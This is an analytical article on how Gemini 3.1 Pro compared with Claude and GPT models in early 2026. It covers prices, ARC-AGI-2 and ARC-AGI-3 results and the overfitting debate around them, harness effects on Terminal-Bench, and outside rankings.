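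Sonnet 4.6 beat the larger Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA, with a rating of 1633 against 1606 in Google's table. A gap of 27 points means judges would prefer Sonnet's work about 54% of the time. For a company that produces hundreds of reports a week, near-equal quality at 60% of the token price could be a good reason to choose Sonnet. The saving would be smaller if Sonnet needed more tokens for the same job.

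Opus still did better than Sonnet overall, leading on 11 of the 15 results in Google's table for which both models have a score. Anthropic also recommended Opus for the deepest reasoning, such as reorganizing a codebase or coordinating several agents. One customer reported that Sonnet matched Opus on OfficeQA, a test of finding and using facts in business documents. After Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, a Databricks executive called it the best in its class on the same test, according to BestHub's *Google Reclaims AI Throne with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Achieving 77.1% ARC‑AGI‑2 Score*.

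### How the three strategies differed

Anthropic and OpenAI built much of their product around long tasks, and both added compaction. Anthropic also added teams of agents and put Claude into Excel and PowerPoint, while OpenAI concentrated on letting users supervise an agent as it works. Businesses were the obvious customers. Fortune described coding as one of the most competitive uses of AI in companies, and reported that by some figures Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI's share of that market. That winter, OpenAI therefore faced competition from Google in chatbots and from Anthropic in programming.

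Google DeepMind described the Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal reasoning models", and Google's announcement focused on complex problem-solving. Gemini 3.1 Pro could take in audio and video, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. A company looking for every safety warning in a 40-minute training video could send the file directly to Gemini, but would have to turn it into still images and a transcript before using GPT-5.3-Codex.

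The contrast is one of emphasis, however. Google DeepMind lists agentic performance and advanced coding first among the suitable uses for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google had said it wanted more progress in agentic work before general availability. Google was competing for the same customers, but from a weaker position in that market.

Price was a clearer difference between Google and Anthropic than between Google and OpenAI. For the law firm's request with 190,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, the list prices give these totals, if every company's system divides the text into the same number of tokens:

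- GPT-5.2: $0.47
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: $0.50
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: $0.72
- Claude Opus 4.6: $1.20

GPT-5.2 is cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro on any request of this kind with more than eight times as much input as output. Google's cost advantage over OpenAI appeared only when Artificial Analysis ran its whole index, which cost $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Opus 4.6, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. GPT-5.2 and Gemini have similar token prices, so GPT-5.2 must have used many more tokens. Opus's higher price per token explains most of the difference between its cost and Gemini's. Customers who chose a lower reasoning effort would see smaller gaps, but also different results.

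The table below gives each model's standard price per million tokens. Google charges more for requests with over 200,000 input tokens, as Anthropic does for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Release date | Input / output price | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Professional work and long-running agents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | $5 / $25 | Difficult coding, long agentic tasks and office work |
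| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 (API: 24 February) | $1.75 / $14 | Agentic coding and other work on a computer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | $3 / $15 | Coding, computer use and office work at lower cost |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 (preview) | $2 / $12 | Complex problems involving text, images, audio, video and code |

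## The 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-2 and what it measures

The most striking number in Google's announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro was its 77.1% score on ARC-AGI-2, which means the model solved 92 or 93 of 120 unpublished puzzles. The benchmark belongs to a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and wanted a test nobody could prepare for, in which every puzzle had a different rule.

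### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle typically contains three pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns per grid. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. A language model receives the grids as rows of numbers from 0 to 9, with one number for each colour. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* says they rely on concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as objects, simple arithmetic and basic spatial relations.

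Here is a small invented puzzle in the same format, with slashes between the rows. In ARC's colour code, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `3 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0` | `3 3 3 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0` |
| Example 2 | `0 0 0 / 0 6 0 / 0 0 0` | `0 6 0 / 0 6 0 / 0 6 0` |
| Example 3 | `0 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 6` | `0 0 6 / 3 3 3 / 0 0 6` |
| Test | `0 6 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 3` | ? |

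Example 1 is consistent with a rule that any coloured cell fills its row, but in Example 2 the magenta cell fills its column. Example 3 shows that green covers magenta where the two lines cross. The answer is therefore `0 6 0 / 0 6 0 / 3 3 3`.

A solver who overlooked the crossing might put a 6 in the middle of the bottom row. Eight of the nine cells would be right, but the answer would score zero because the whole grid has to match. ARC allows two attempts at each test grid, so a solver who was unsure about the crossing could submit both versions.

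Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much harder than this one. Many require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or infer a symbol's meaning from the examples. People need about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the next test in the series.

### Human testing and "verified" scores

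The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on more than 400 people, with two to ten attempting each puzzle. It kept only puzzles that at least two people solved, so every puzzle can be solved by some people, but a typical person might not solve them all. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still have qualified. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% therefore doesn't mean it scored 23 points below an ordinary person.

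The foundation divides the puzzles into sets according to who can see them. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three sets of 120 (one public, one semi-private and one private). The foundation balanced the three sets of 120 so that scores on them should be comparable.

The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to a company's servers, which creates some risk of a leak. It had tested Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so puzzles from this set had probably already passed through Google's systems. The foundation describes leakage as a risk and has not accused Google of using the puzzles. It keeps the private set for its own competition, where the best entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

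A "verified" score is one the foundation has certified using its hidden puzzles. When ARC Prize announced this programme, it also appointed an academic panel to audit the process and named five AI companies as sponsors of its next benchmark. Its testing policy denies sponsors access to unpublished test data and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about testing it or publishing its results. Verification therefore protects well against a company exaggerating its score or testing its model on public puzzles, but it can't show what the model saw in training.

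### What the score cost

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle and 77% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.96, according to the foundation's results, which Mowshowitz quoted at the time. The table compares the ARC-AGI-2 result with others from the same winter. The last column shows the cost per puzzle divided by the share of puzzles solved.

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
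|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 52.9% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |
| Deep Think, updated | 12 February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |

Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement over Gemini 3 Pro must have come from changes to the model rather than longer reasoning. At the token price the two models shared, Gemini 3 Pro's $0.81 per puzzle would pay for up to 67,500 output tokens, and the extra 15 cents that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost would pay for at most 12,500 more. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore used at most about a fifth more tokens to solve two and a half times as many puzzles.

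The lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain. A score of 77.1% on 120 puzzles has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, if the puzzles are a random sample of those the foundation might have written. Gemini led by 7.9 points, or nine or ten puzzles. Both models were tested on the same set, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the margin suggests, but a different set could have produced a noticeably smaller gap. Chance can't explain Gemini's lower cost, which was little more than a quarter of Opus's, or its gain of 46 points (about 55 puzzles) over Gemini 3 Pro.

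Deep Think beat the ordinary model by 7.5 points, or nine puzzles. The whole set cost about $1,634 to run with Deep Think and $115 with the ordinary model, so each extra solution cost about $169. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the earlier version of Deep Think used 138,000, although both found the answer. Deep Think apparently uses many tokens on easy puzzles as well as hard ones, which raises its cost.

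Other companies' software can also raise a model's score, again at a high price. The startup Poetiq built a harness that has the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. With Gemini 3 Pro, the harness scored 54% at $31 per puzzle, or about $131 for each additional puzzle solved. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23 points higher at about a thirtieth of the cost. IntuitionLabs lists a score of 95.1% for a system that the company Imbue built around Gemini 3.1, but that score reflects Imbue's software as well as Google's model.

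### The overfitting argument

Hidden puzzles prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can still train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles. In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns its training material too closely and performs worse on anything different. ARC Prize (2025) argued in December 2025 that a new form of overfitting was helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* later described how this could work:

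1. Reasoning models can solve problems that differ somewhat from those in their training data.
2. The hidden puzzles are of the same general kind as the public ones, so a developer can produce puzzles that resemble them without ever seeing them.
3. A computer can check the answers. A developer can therefore ask a model to write new puzzles and solve them, and keep only the correct solutions.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to those solutions, then repeats the process, if necessary with millions of puzzles.

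After such training, most hidden puzzles would be close to something the model had already practised. A model that had seen thousands of puzzles about cells that grow into lines would recognize the invented puzzle above and only have to work out which colour went in which direction. It would still have to reason, but much less than the test is meant to require. The public and hidden sets are balanced to make scores comparable, which also makes the public puzzles better practice for the hidden ones.

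The foundation's evidence came from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in November 2025. The model's reasoning contained the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The foundation had sent only numbers, and its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model paired both numbers with the colours ARC uses for them. A model that matched ten colours to ten numbers at random would get both right once in 90 tries. The foundation concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training.

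That conclusion is convincing, but it falls well short of explaining the score. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with many programs and articles about them, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web data. The code, in which 3 means green, also doesn't help a model find a hidden rule. The foundation wrote that the overfitting might have happened "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it didn't know how much the overfitting had helped.

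The evidence also concerns an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on that model, so it probably had the same familiarity with ARC. But Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31.1%, so that familiarity can't by itself account for the rise to 77.1%. For familiarity to explain the rise, Google would have had to add more ARC-like puzzles in the later training, and it hasn't disclosed what that training contained.

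Puzzle-specific training works, and it can help more than general training, at least at the lower end of the scale. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles and scored 24% with a model of 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A network with only 7 million parameters and no general pretraining scored 8%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, had scored 1.3% when the benchmark came out.

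However, the foundation regards high ARC scores as evidence of real progress in reasoning, because language models that answer without reasoning still do badly even on ARC-AGI-1. The 77.1% score could reflect both better general reasoning and more practice with this kind of puzzle, but nobody outside Google can measure how much each contributed.

### Tests of whether the model understood the rule

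A solver who has understood the rule of a puzzle should be able to do more than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a study from September 2026, tested this on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. They gave five models the usual examples and then set five further tasks for each puzzle. With the invented puzzle above, a model would have to:

- write a program that applies the rule to any grid
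- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair, such as one with magenta on top at the crossing
- work backwards from an output to an input that could have produced it.

The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, which none of the models could have seen in training. They ran every test twice, with these results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

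| Task | 400 public puzzles | 50 new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the grid (the normal ARC task) | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Write a program | 79.2% | 12.0% |
| Judge five pairs | 75.9% | 19.0% |
| Make a new pair | 88.0% | 42.0% |
| Repair a pair | 85.8% | 32.0% |
| Work backwards | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| Pass all five further tasks | 58.2% | 4.0% |

On the public puzzles, the model often completed a grid correctly and then failed at least one other use of the same rule. Its score drops partly because it has to pass five tasks instead of one. If the five results were independent, the model would have passed all five tasks on 40.0% of the puzzles. The actual figure is higher because a model that infers a puzzle's rule tends to do well on all its tasks.

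The scoring also magnifies small errors, especially in the judging task, where one wrong verdict out of five counts as a failure. On puzzles for which Gemini had already written a correct program, it misjudged 154 of 3,365 pairs, or 4.6%. At that rate it would get all five right only about 79% of the time. Still, these errors show that the model can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it.

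Gemini's scores dropped much more on the new puzzles. It completed less than half of the grids and passed all five further tasks in only 4 of 100 trials. At judging pairs, it barely beat a program that always answers "invalid", which would score 16.0%. A drop like this would be expected if practice with familiar puzzles had inflated the public result, but it can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone because the new puzzles were also harder. Beger and colleagues estimated their difficulty as between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

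Claude Opus 4.6 completed 87.6% of the public grids, slightly fewer than Gemini, but 64.0% of the new ones, far more than Gemini. Gemini may have depended more on familiarity with the old puzzles. But Claude also used roughly twice as many tokens as Gemini on the new puzzles, and the extra reasoning could account for its advantage.

These results can't be used to correct the 77.1% score. PotARCin used low reasoning effort and counted only one attempt, whereas ARC allows two. Gemini can do better than the 89.1% it scored here, since it scored 98% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles under the foundation's conditions. The study didn't use ARC-AGI-2 puzzles or measure how many people would pass all five further tasks. Its strongest implication for Google's claim is that a correct grid is limited evidence of understanding, because the model could often produce the grid without being able to use the rule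 in other ways.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small computer games without explaining the rules or the goal. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. They have to experiment, notice what changes and work out what counts as winning. For each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level on their first encounter. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

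Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

These percentages measure efficiency, not the share of games won. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for models that need far fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

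Quite different performances could therefore produce a score of 0.40%. A model could get it by completing the first level in about three of the 55 semi-private games as efficiently as a person and failing everything else. It could also get it by completing the first level of every game with four times as many actions as a person. Both would be poor results, but the second model would have made some progress in every game.

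The scoring also explains why the differences between published figures hardly matter. A copy of the launch leaderboard on the site Elektrine lists Gemini 3.1 Pro with a "success rate" of 0.2% and a cost of $2,200, and puts GPT-5.4 in first place. The 0.40% in the foundation's own April 2026 paper is the better figure to cite. But the 0.2-point difference is equivalent to less than two opening levels completed at human efficiency across the whole set, so rankings of models with scores this low mean little.

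ARC-AGI-3 offers good evidence that a model could do well on ARC-AGI-2 and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar task by trial and error. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a typical failure by Claude Opus 4.7. In a game about painting a pattern, the model identified within six steps that one action turned a bucket and another poured the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and then pour.

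The test conditions probably contributed to the low scores. The official harness gave models no tools and carried forward only the text of their replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this set-up discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every action. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation has since changed its prompt, after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models.

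*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more favourable picture of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short lines of text in place of the large grids, and Gemini completed every level. Gemini averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people.

The result suggests that much of Gemini's difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 lay in reading the grids or keeping track of the game, rather than in finding the rules. But besides changing the display, the researchers used a harness that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and didn't penalize extra steps. Some of the original games depend on spatial relations, which the text versions couldn't reproduce exactly. The foundation had also made its public games easier than the hidden ones. And the comparison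 uses the best human attempt and the best Gemini run on each game, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the model would succeed.

DiG-bench itself consists of 70 other text games with hidden rules, and these were much harder for Gemini. In one, the player has to discover that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, although some needed more than an hour. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games, but it beat 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and goal.

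Gemini could evidently follow the rules of these games, and its main difficulty was discovering them. ARC-AGI-2 also tests rule discovery, but it supplies a few well-chosen examples that contain all the necessary information. In DiG-bench, the player has to produce its own examples by deciding what to try. Gemini also found rules in the five rebuilt games, whose format is quite different, so its 77.1% is less likely to have come only from practice with static puzzles. The 52 games it lost show that this ability was still narrow.

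### Scores since February 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score compared well with those of other standard models that spring. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 73.3% for GPT-5.4 in March and 75.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. The later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.1% at $2.74 per puzzle, nearly three times Gemini's cost. OpenAI's slower and more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3%. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

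As of 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the highest score on ARC-AGI-2, 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 94.2%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 scores 100.00% and Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%. Eight months earlier, the best model on that benchmark scored 0.50%.

Part of that rise comes from a change in the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the model in September. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared the higher score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored under standard conditions. Even the lower score is far above any from the spring,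 so the models have also improved greatly. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not consider it proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world problems.

Some current models still score high on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but very low on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1%, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

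## Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall: Google's table, outside rankings and users

ARC-AGI-2 is one of 16 benchmarks in the comparison table that Google published with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google lists three of them under two sets of conditions, so the new model has scores in 19 rows. (A twentieth row lists only rivals' Terminal-Bench results with other harnesses.) Gemini 3.1 Pro is alone in first place in ten rows, ties for first in three and trails in six.

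| Type | Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer very hard academic questions | 44.4% | Opus 4.6, 40.0% |
| | The same, with search and code | | 51.4% | Opus 4.6, 53.1% |
| | ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule of a grid puzzle | 77.1% | Opus 4.6, 68.8% |
| | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.3% | GPT-5.2, 92.4% |
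| | MMMLU | Answer questions in many languages | 92.6% | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.8% |
| | MMMU-Pro | Answer questions about images and diagrams | 80.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, 81.0% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work at a command line | 68.5% | Opus 4.6, 65.4% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in Python software | 80.6% | Opus 4.6, 80.8% |
| | SWE-Bench Pro | Fix software in several languages | 54.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 56.8% |
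| | LiveCodeBench Pro | Solve programming-contest problems | 2887 (Elo) | Gemini 3 Pro, 2439 |
| | SciCode | Write code for scientific research | 59% | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% |
| Agentic work | APEX-Agents | Complete long professional tasks | 33.5% | Opus 4.6, 29.8% |
| | GDPval-AA | Produce office work such as reports | 1317 (Elo) | Sonnet 4.6, 1633 |
| | τ2-bench, retail | Handle a shop's customer requests | 90.8% | Opus 4.6, 91.9% |
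| | τ2-bench, telecoms | Handle a phone company's requests | 99.3% | Opus 4.6, 99.3% |
| | MCP Atlas | Combine several outside tools | 69.2% | Sonnet 4.6, 61.3% |
| | BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 85.9% | Opus 4.6, 84.0% |
| Long inputs | MRCR v2, 128,000 tokens | Reproduce one of eight similar replies | 84.9% | Sonnet 4.6, 84.9% |
| | MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | | 26.3% | Gemini 3 Pro, 26.3% |

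Gemini led three of the six agentic rows, so it was not simply strong at reasoning and weak at agentic work. Its worst result by far was on GDPval-AA, where a judge compares finished pieces of work. A spreadsheet for a client can contain the right figures and still be badly organized or incomplete, whereas a BrowseComp search ends in a short answer that is either right or wrong.

In seven of the 16 rows of Google's table without a tie, less than two percentage points separated Gemini 3.1 Pro from the best other model. Opus 4.6's lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to one problem in 500. Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed its predecessor by half a point on MMMU-Pro, but it came first when Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark. Without the seven close rows, Gemini has seven wins and two losses, a better record than it has across all 16.

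The blank cells work in Gemini's favour. GPT-5.3-Codex has a score in only two of the 19 rows, and Terminal-Bench is the only one of Gemini's ten wins that includes it. LiveCodeBench Pro has no score for either Claude model. Comparing Gemini with one rival at a time avoids some of this problem, because each comparison uses only the rows in which both models have a score:

- Against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini won 11 rows, lost four and tied one.
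- Against GPT-5.2, it won 16 and lost two.
- Against GPT-5.3-Codex, it won one and lost one.

Gemini was clearly ahead of GPT-5.2 and somewhat ahead of Opus 4.6 on the tests Google selected. The table has too few results for GPT-5.3-Codex to rank it against Gemini.

### How the press counted

Several websites tallied the results in Google's table, and the tallies below all differ. The count in S5 Labs' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Leads 12 of 18 Benchmarks* (2026) matches the table if ties count as wins and the million-token row is left out. S5 Labs described the 18 benchmarks as "tracked by independent evaluators", although its Gemini scores are the same as Google's. It also wrote that Google hadn't published a SWE-bench Verified score, but Google's table includes one, and Gemini lost that row.

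The website Bitdoze, which charted the results, counted 11 wins out of 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That fits Google's table if both long-input rows are left out and ties again count as wins.

AlgeriaTech's *A Frontier Model That Finally Wins on Both Score and Price* reported a "13-of-16 Benchmark Sweep". Google's table can yield that count under generous rules, where each benchmark counts once, a win or tie under either set of conditions is enough, and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't count as a competitor. Gemini 3.1 Pro then loses only SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and GDPval-AA. But AlgeriaTech's list of wins starts with Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience, which aren't in Google's table, so the count and the list probably came from different sets of tests.

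Briefly's *Google germinates Gemini 3.1 Pro in ongoing AI model race*, a digest of an article in The Register, is more careful. It says Gemini outscored its commercial rivals in the majority of the benchmarks Google cited, then names the main exceptions. Gemini led in 10 of the 19, a narrow majority.

### Terminal-Bench and the choice of harness

Gemini's lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 depends on the harness. When both models used Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model, Gemini scored 68.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.7%. With OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Gemini led by about three tasks on Terminus-2, while GPT-5.3-Codex gained about eleven by switching to the Codex harness.

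The testing company Vals AI ran Gemini with the common harness and got 67.42%, about one task fewer than Google reported (*Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 2026), so Google's figure seems sound.

Gemini also scores much higher with a different harness, the software around it. In April 2026, Codesota, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.8% with Terminus-KIRA and 80.2% with TongAgents. The TongAgents harness added nearly 12 points to Google's result, about as much as the Codex harness added to OpenAI's. The gap between Gemini's 68.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex's 77.3% therefore reflects the harnesses more than the models.

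The 77.3% still mattered to a programmer choosing a product in February, however, because OpenAI sold its model together with the harness that had produced that score. A Gemini customer would have needed another developer's harness to score as well. OpenAI could reasonably claim to have the stronger package for command-line work, even though Gemini was slightly ahead when both models had the same tools.

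### What the office-work rating implies

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, so the gap between two models can be converted into an expected share of wins. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the standard formula for A's expected share is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 1317 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 1633, a gap of 316 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.79, and 10^0.79 is about 6.17. When both models write a report for the same assignment, the judge would therefore be expected to prefer Gemini's about 14% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 6.17).

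The same calculation gives Gemini 16% against Opus 4.6 and 30% against GPT-5.2. It gives 67% against Gemini 3 Pro, so Google had made real progress from a low starting point. The formula predicts these percentages from the ratings rather than counting actual comparisons, and it assumes that one number can describe a model's strength against every opponent. Even so, a gap of 316 points is too large to dismiss. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, also placed Gemini behind GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

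This is the most important loss in the table for a business that wants finished documents. It is easy to miss in a tally of rows, which counts the 316-point deficit the same as the one-problem gap between Gemini and Opus on SWE-bench Verified.

### The million-token row

In Google's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro ties for first place on the longest inputs with Gemini 3 Pro, the only other model with a score. Google marked the rest "Not supported", although Anthropic had reported 76% for Opus 4.6 on a million-token version of this test, about 50 points above Gemini's 26.3%.

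The two figures may not be fully comparable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers a smaller model in the same series, describes the 128,000-token result as cumulative and the million-token result as "pointwise". A cumulative score includes shorter inputs, while a pointwise score covers only inputs at the full length, which are the hardest. If Anthropic averaged over a range of lengths, its figure would be higher for that reason alone. The two companies may also have used different conversations.

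A difference in averaging is unlikely to explain the whole 50-point gap, so Opus 4.6 was probably much better at this task. Including Anthropic's score would turn the tie into a loss and change the tally to ten wins, two ties and seven losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was also the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini was cheaper for a customer who wanted to put a million tokens of contracts into one request, but there was less reason to trust it to keep similar clauses apart.

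### Outside rankings in February and March 2026

The strongest evidence for a Google lead came from Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 points on its Intelligence Index, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 53, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 at 51 each, and GLM-5 at 50. Gemini's four-point lead was large compared with the previous one on this version of the index, when GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by two points, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

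Testing Gemini cost $892, less than half as much as testing GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2 used 130 million tokens, more than twice as many as Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GLM-5 cost $547, 39% less than Gemini, but scored seven points lower.

Gemini came first on six of the ten tests in the index: those for command-line work, scientific programming, science questions and factual recall, plus Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. It scored 18% on CritPt, more than five points above the next model and about nine above Gemini 3 Pro.

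Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 53% of the questions on the factual recall test correctly. It gave false answers to half of the rest, or about 23 or 24 of every 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, with similar knowledge but a rate of 88% instead of 50%, would have given about 41. The drop is large for anyone who relies on the answers, but false answers to nearly a quarter of hard factual questions are still a lot.

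The index ranking depends on how much weight office work receives. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives the results on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, as 40% for Gemini and 57% for Sonnet 4.6. (These appear to be Elo ratings converted to a 100-point scale, not shares of comparisons won.) Gemini therefore trails Sonnet by 17 points on this test, but it leads by six on the Intelligence Index. If a company combined the index with an extra measure of GDPval-AA, the two models would tie at roughly 52.6 points when the extra measure made up about 26% of the score. A law firm or consultancy could easily give office work more weight than that.

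The race was much closer on Epoch AI's index, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 156 points and OpenAI's December model scored 157. One point is less than four weeks of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimates, so the three models were effectively level. Their results on individual tests differed widely. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Gemini scored 74% and Opus 47%. On MirrorCode, a software-engineering test, Gemini scored 9% and Opus 33%. On chess puzzles, the OpenAI model scored 60%, Gemini 51% and Opus 21%. A buyer would learn more from the test closest to their intended use than from the overall score.

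Epoch AI also found a wider gap than Google did on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing. Google's table has Gemini and Opus 4.6 almost level, while Epoch AI's results have Gemini at 76% and Opus at 79%.

Mowshowitz collected several other rankings, most of them favourable to Google. Gemini scored 79.93 on LiveBench, which combines tests in several subjects, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.6 points lower. Gemini was also first on ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images. In a coding ranking by the company Brokk, it was in the top tier with GPT-5.2, behind only Google's smaller Flash model, while Opus was a tier lower.

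Reports conflict about the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization. Mowshowitz found Gemini far ahead there, both overall and on text. But *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is here*, a digest of launch coverage, says that Opus 4.6 still led the text ranking. Mowshowitz wrote later, after Google had released another model in the series, so CAIS had probably not yet added Gemini 3.1 Pro when the digest appeared.

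APEX-Agents is the best outside evidence that Gemini could do agentic work. Mercor built it from long tasks in investment banking, consulting and law. According to Mercor, Gemini took first place overall and completed five tasks that no model had completed before. Its score was 33.5%, so it still failed about two tasks in three. It led in banking and consulting, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash kept a narrow lead in law. Briefly's *Google's new Gemini Pro model has record benchmark scores-again* quotes Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, as saying the results showed "how quickly agents are improving at real knowledge work".

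Gemini came first on APEX-Agents but well behind on GDPval-AA, although both concern professional work. They evidently measure different things, since APEX-Agents scores models on completing tasks, whereas GDPval-AA compares the quality of their work. Gemini may have completed more tasks than its rivals but produced less polished documents, though the published scores aren't detailed enough to confirm this.

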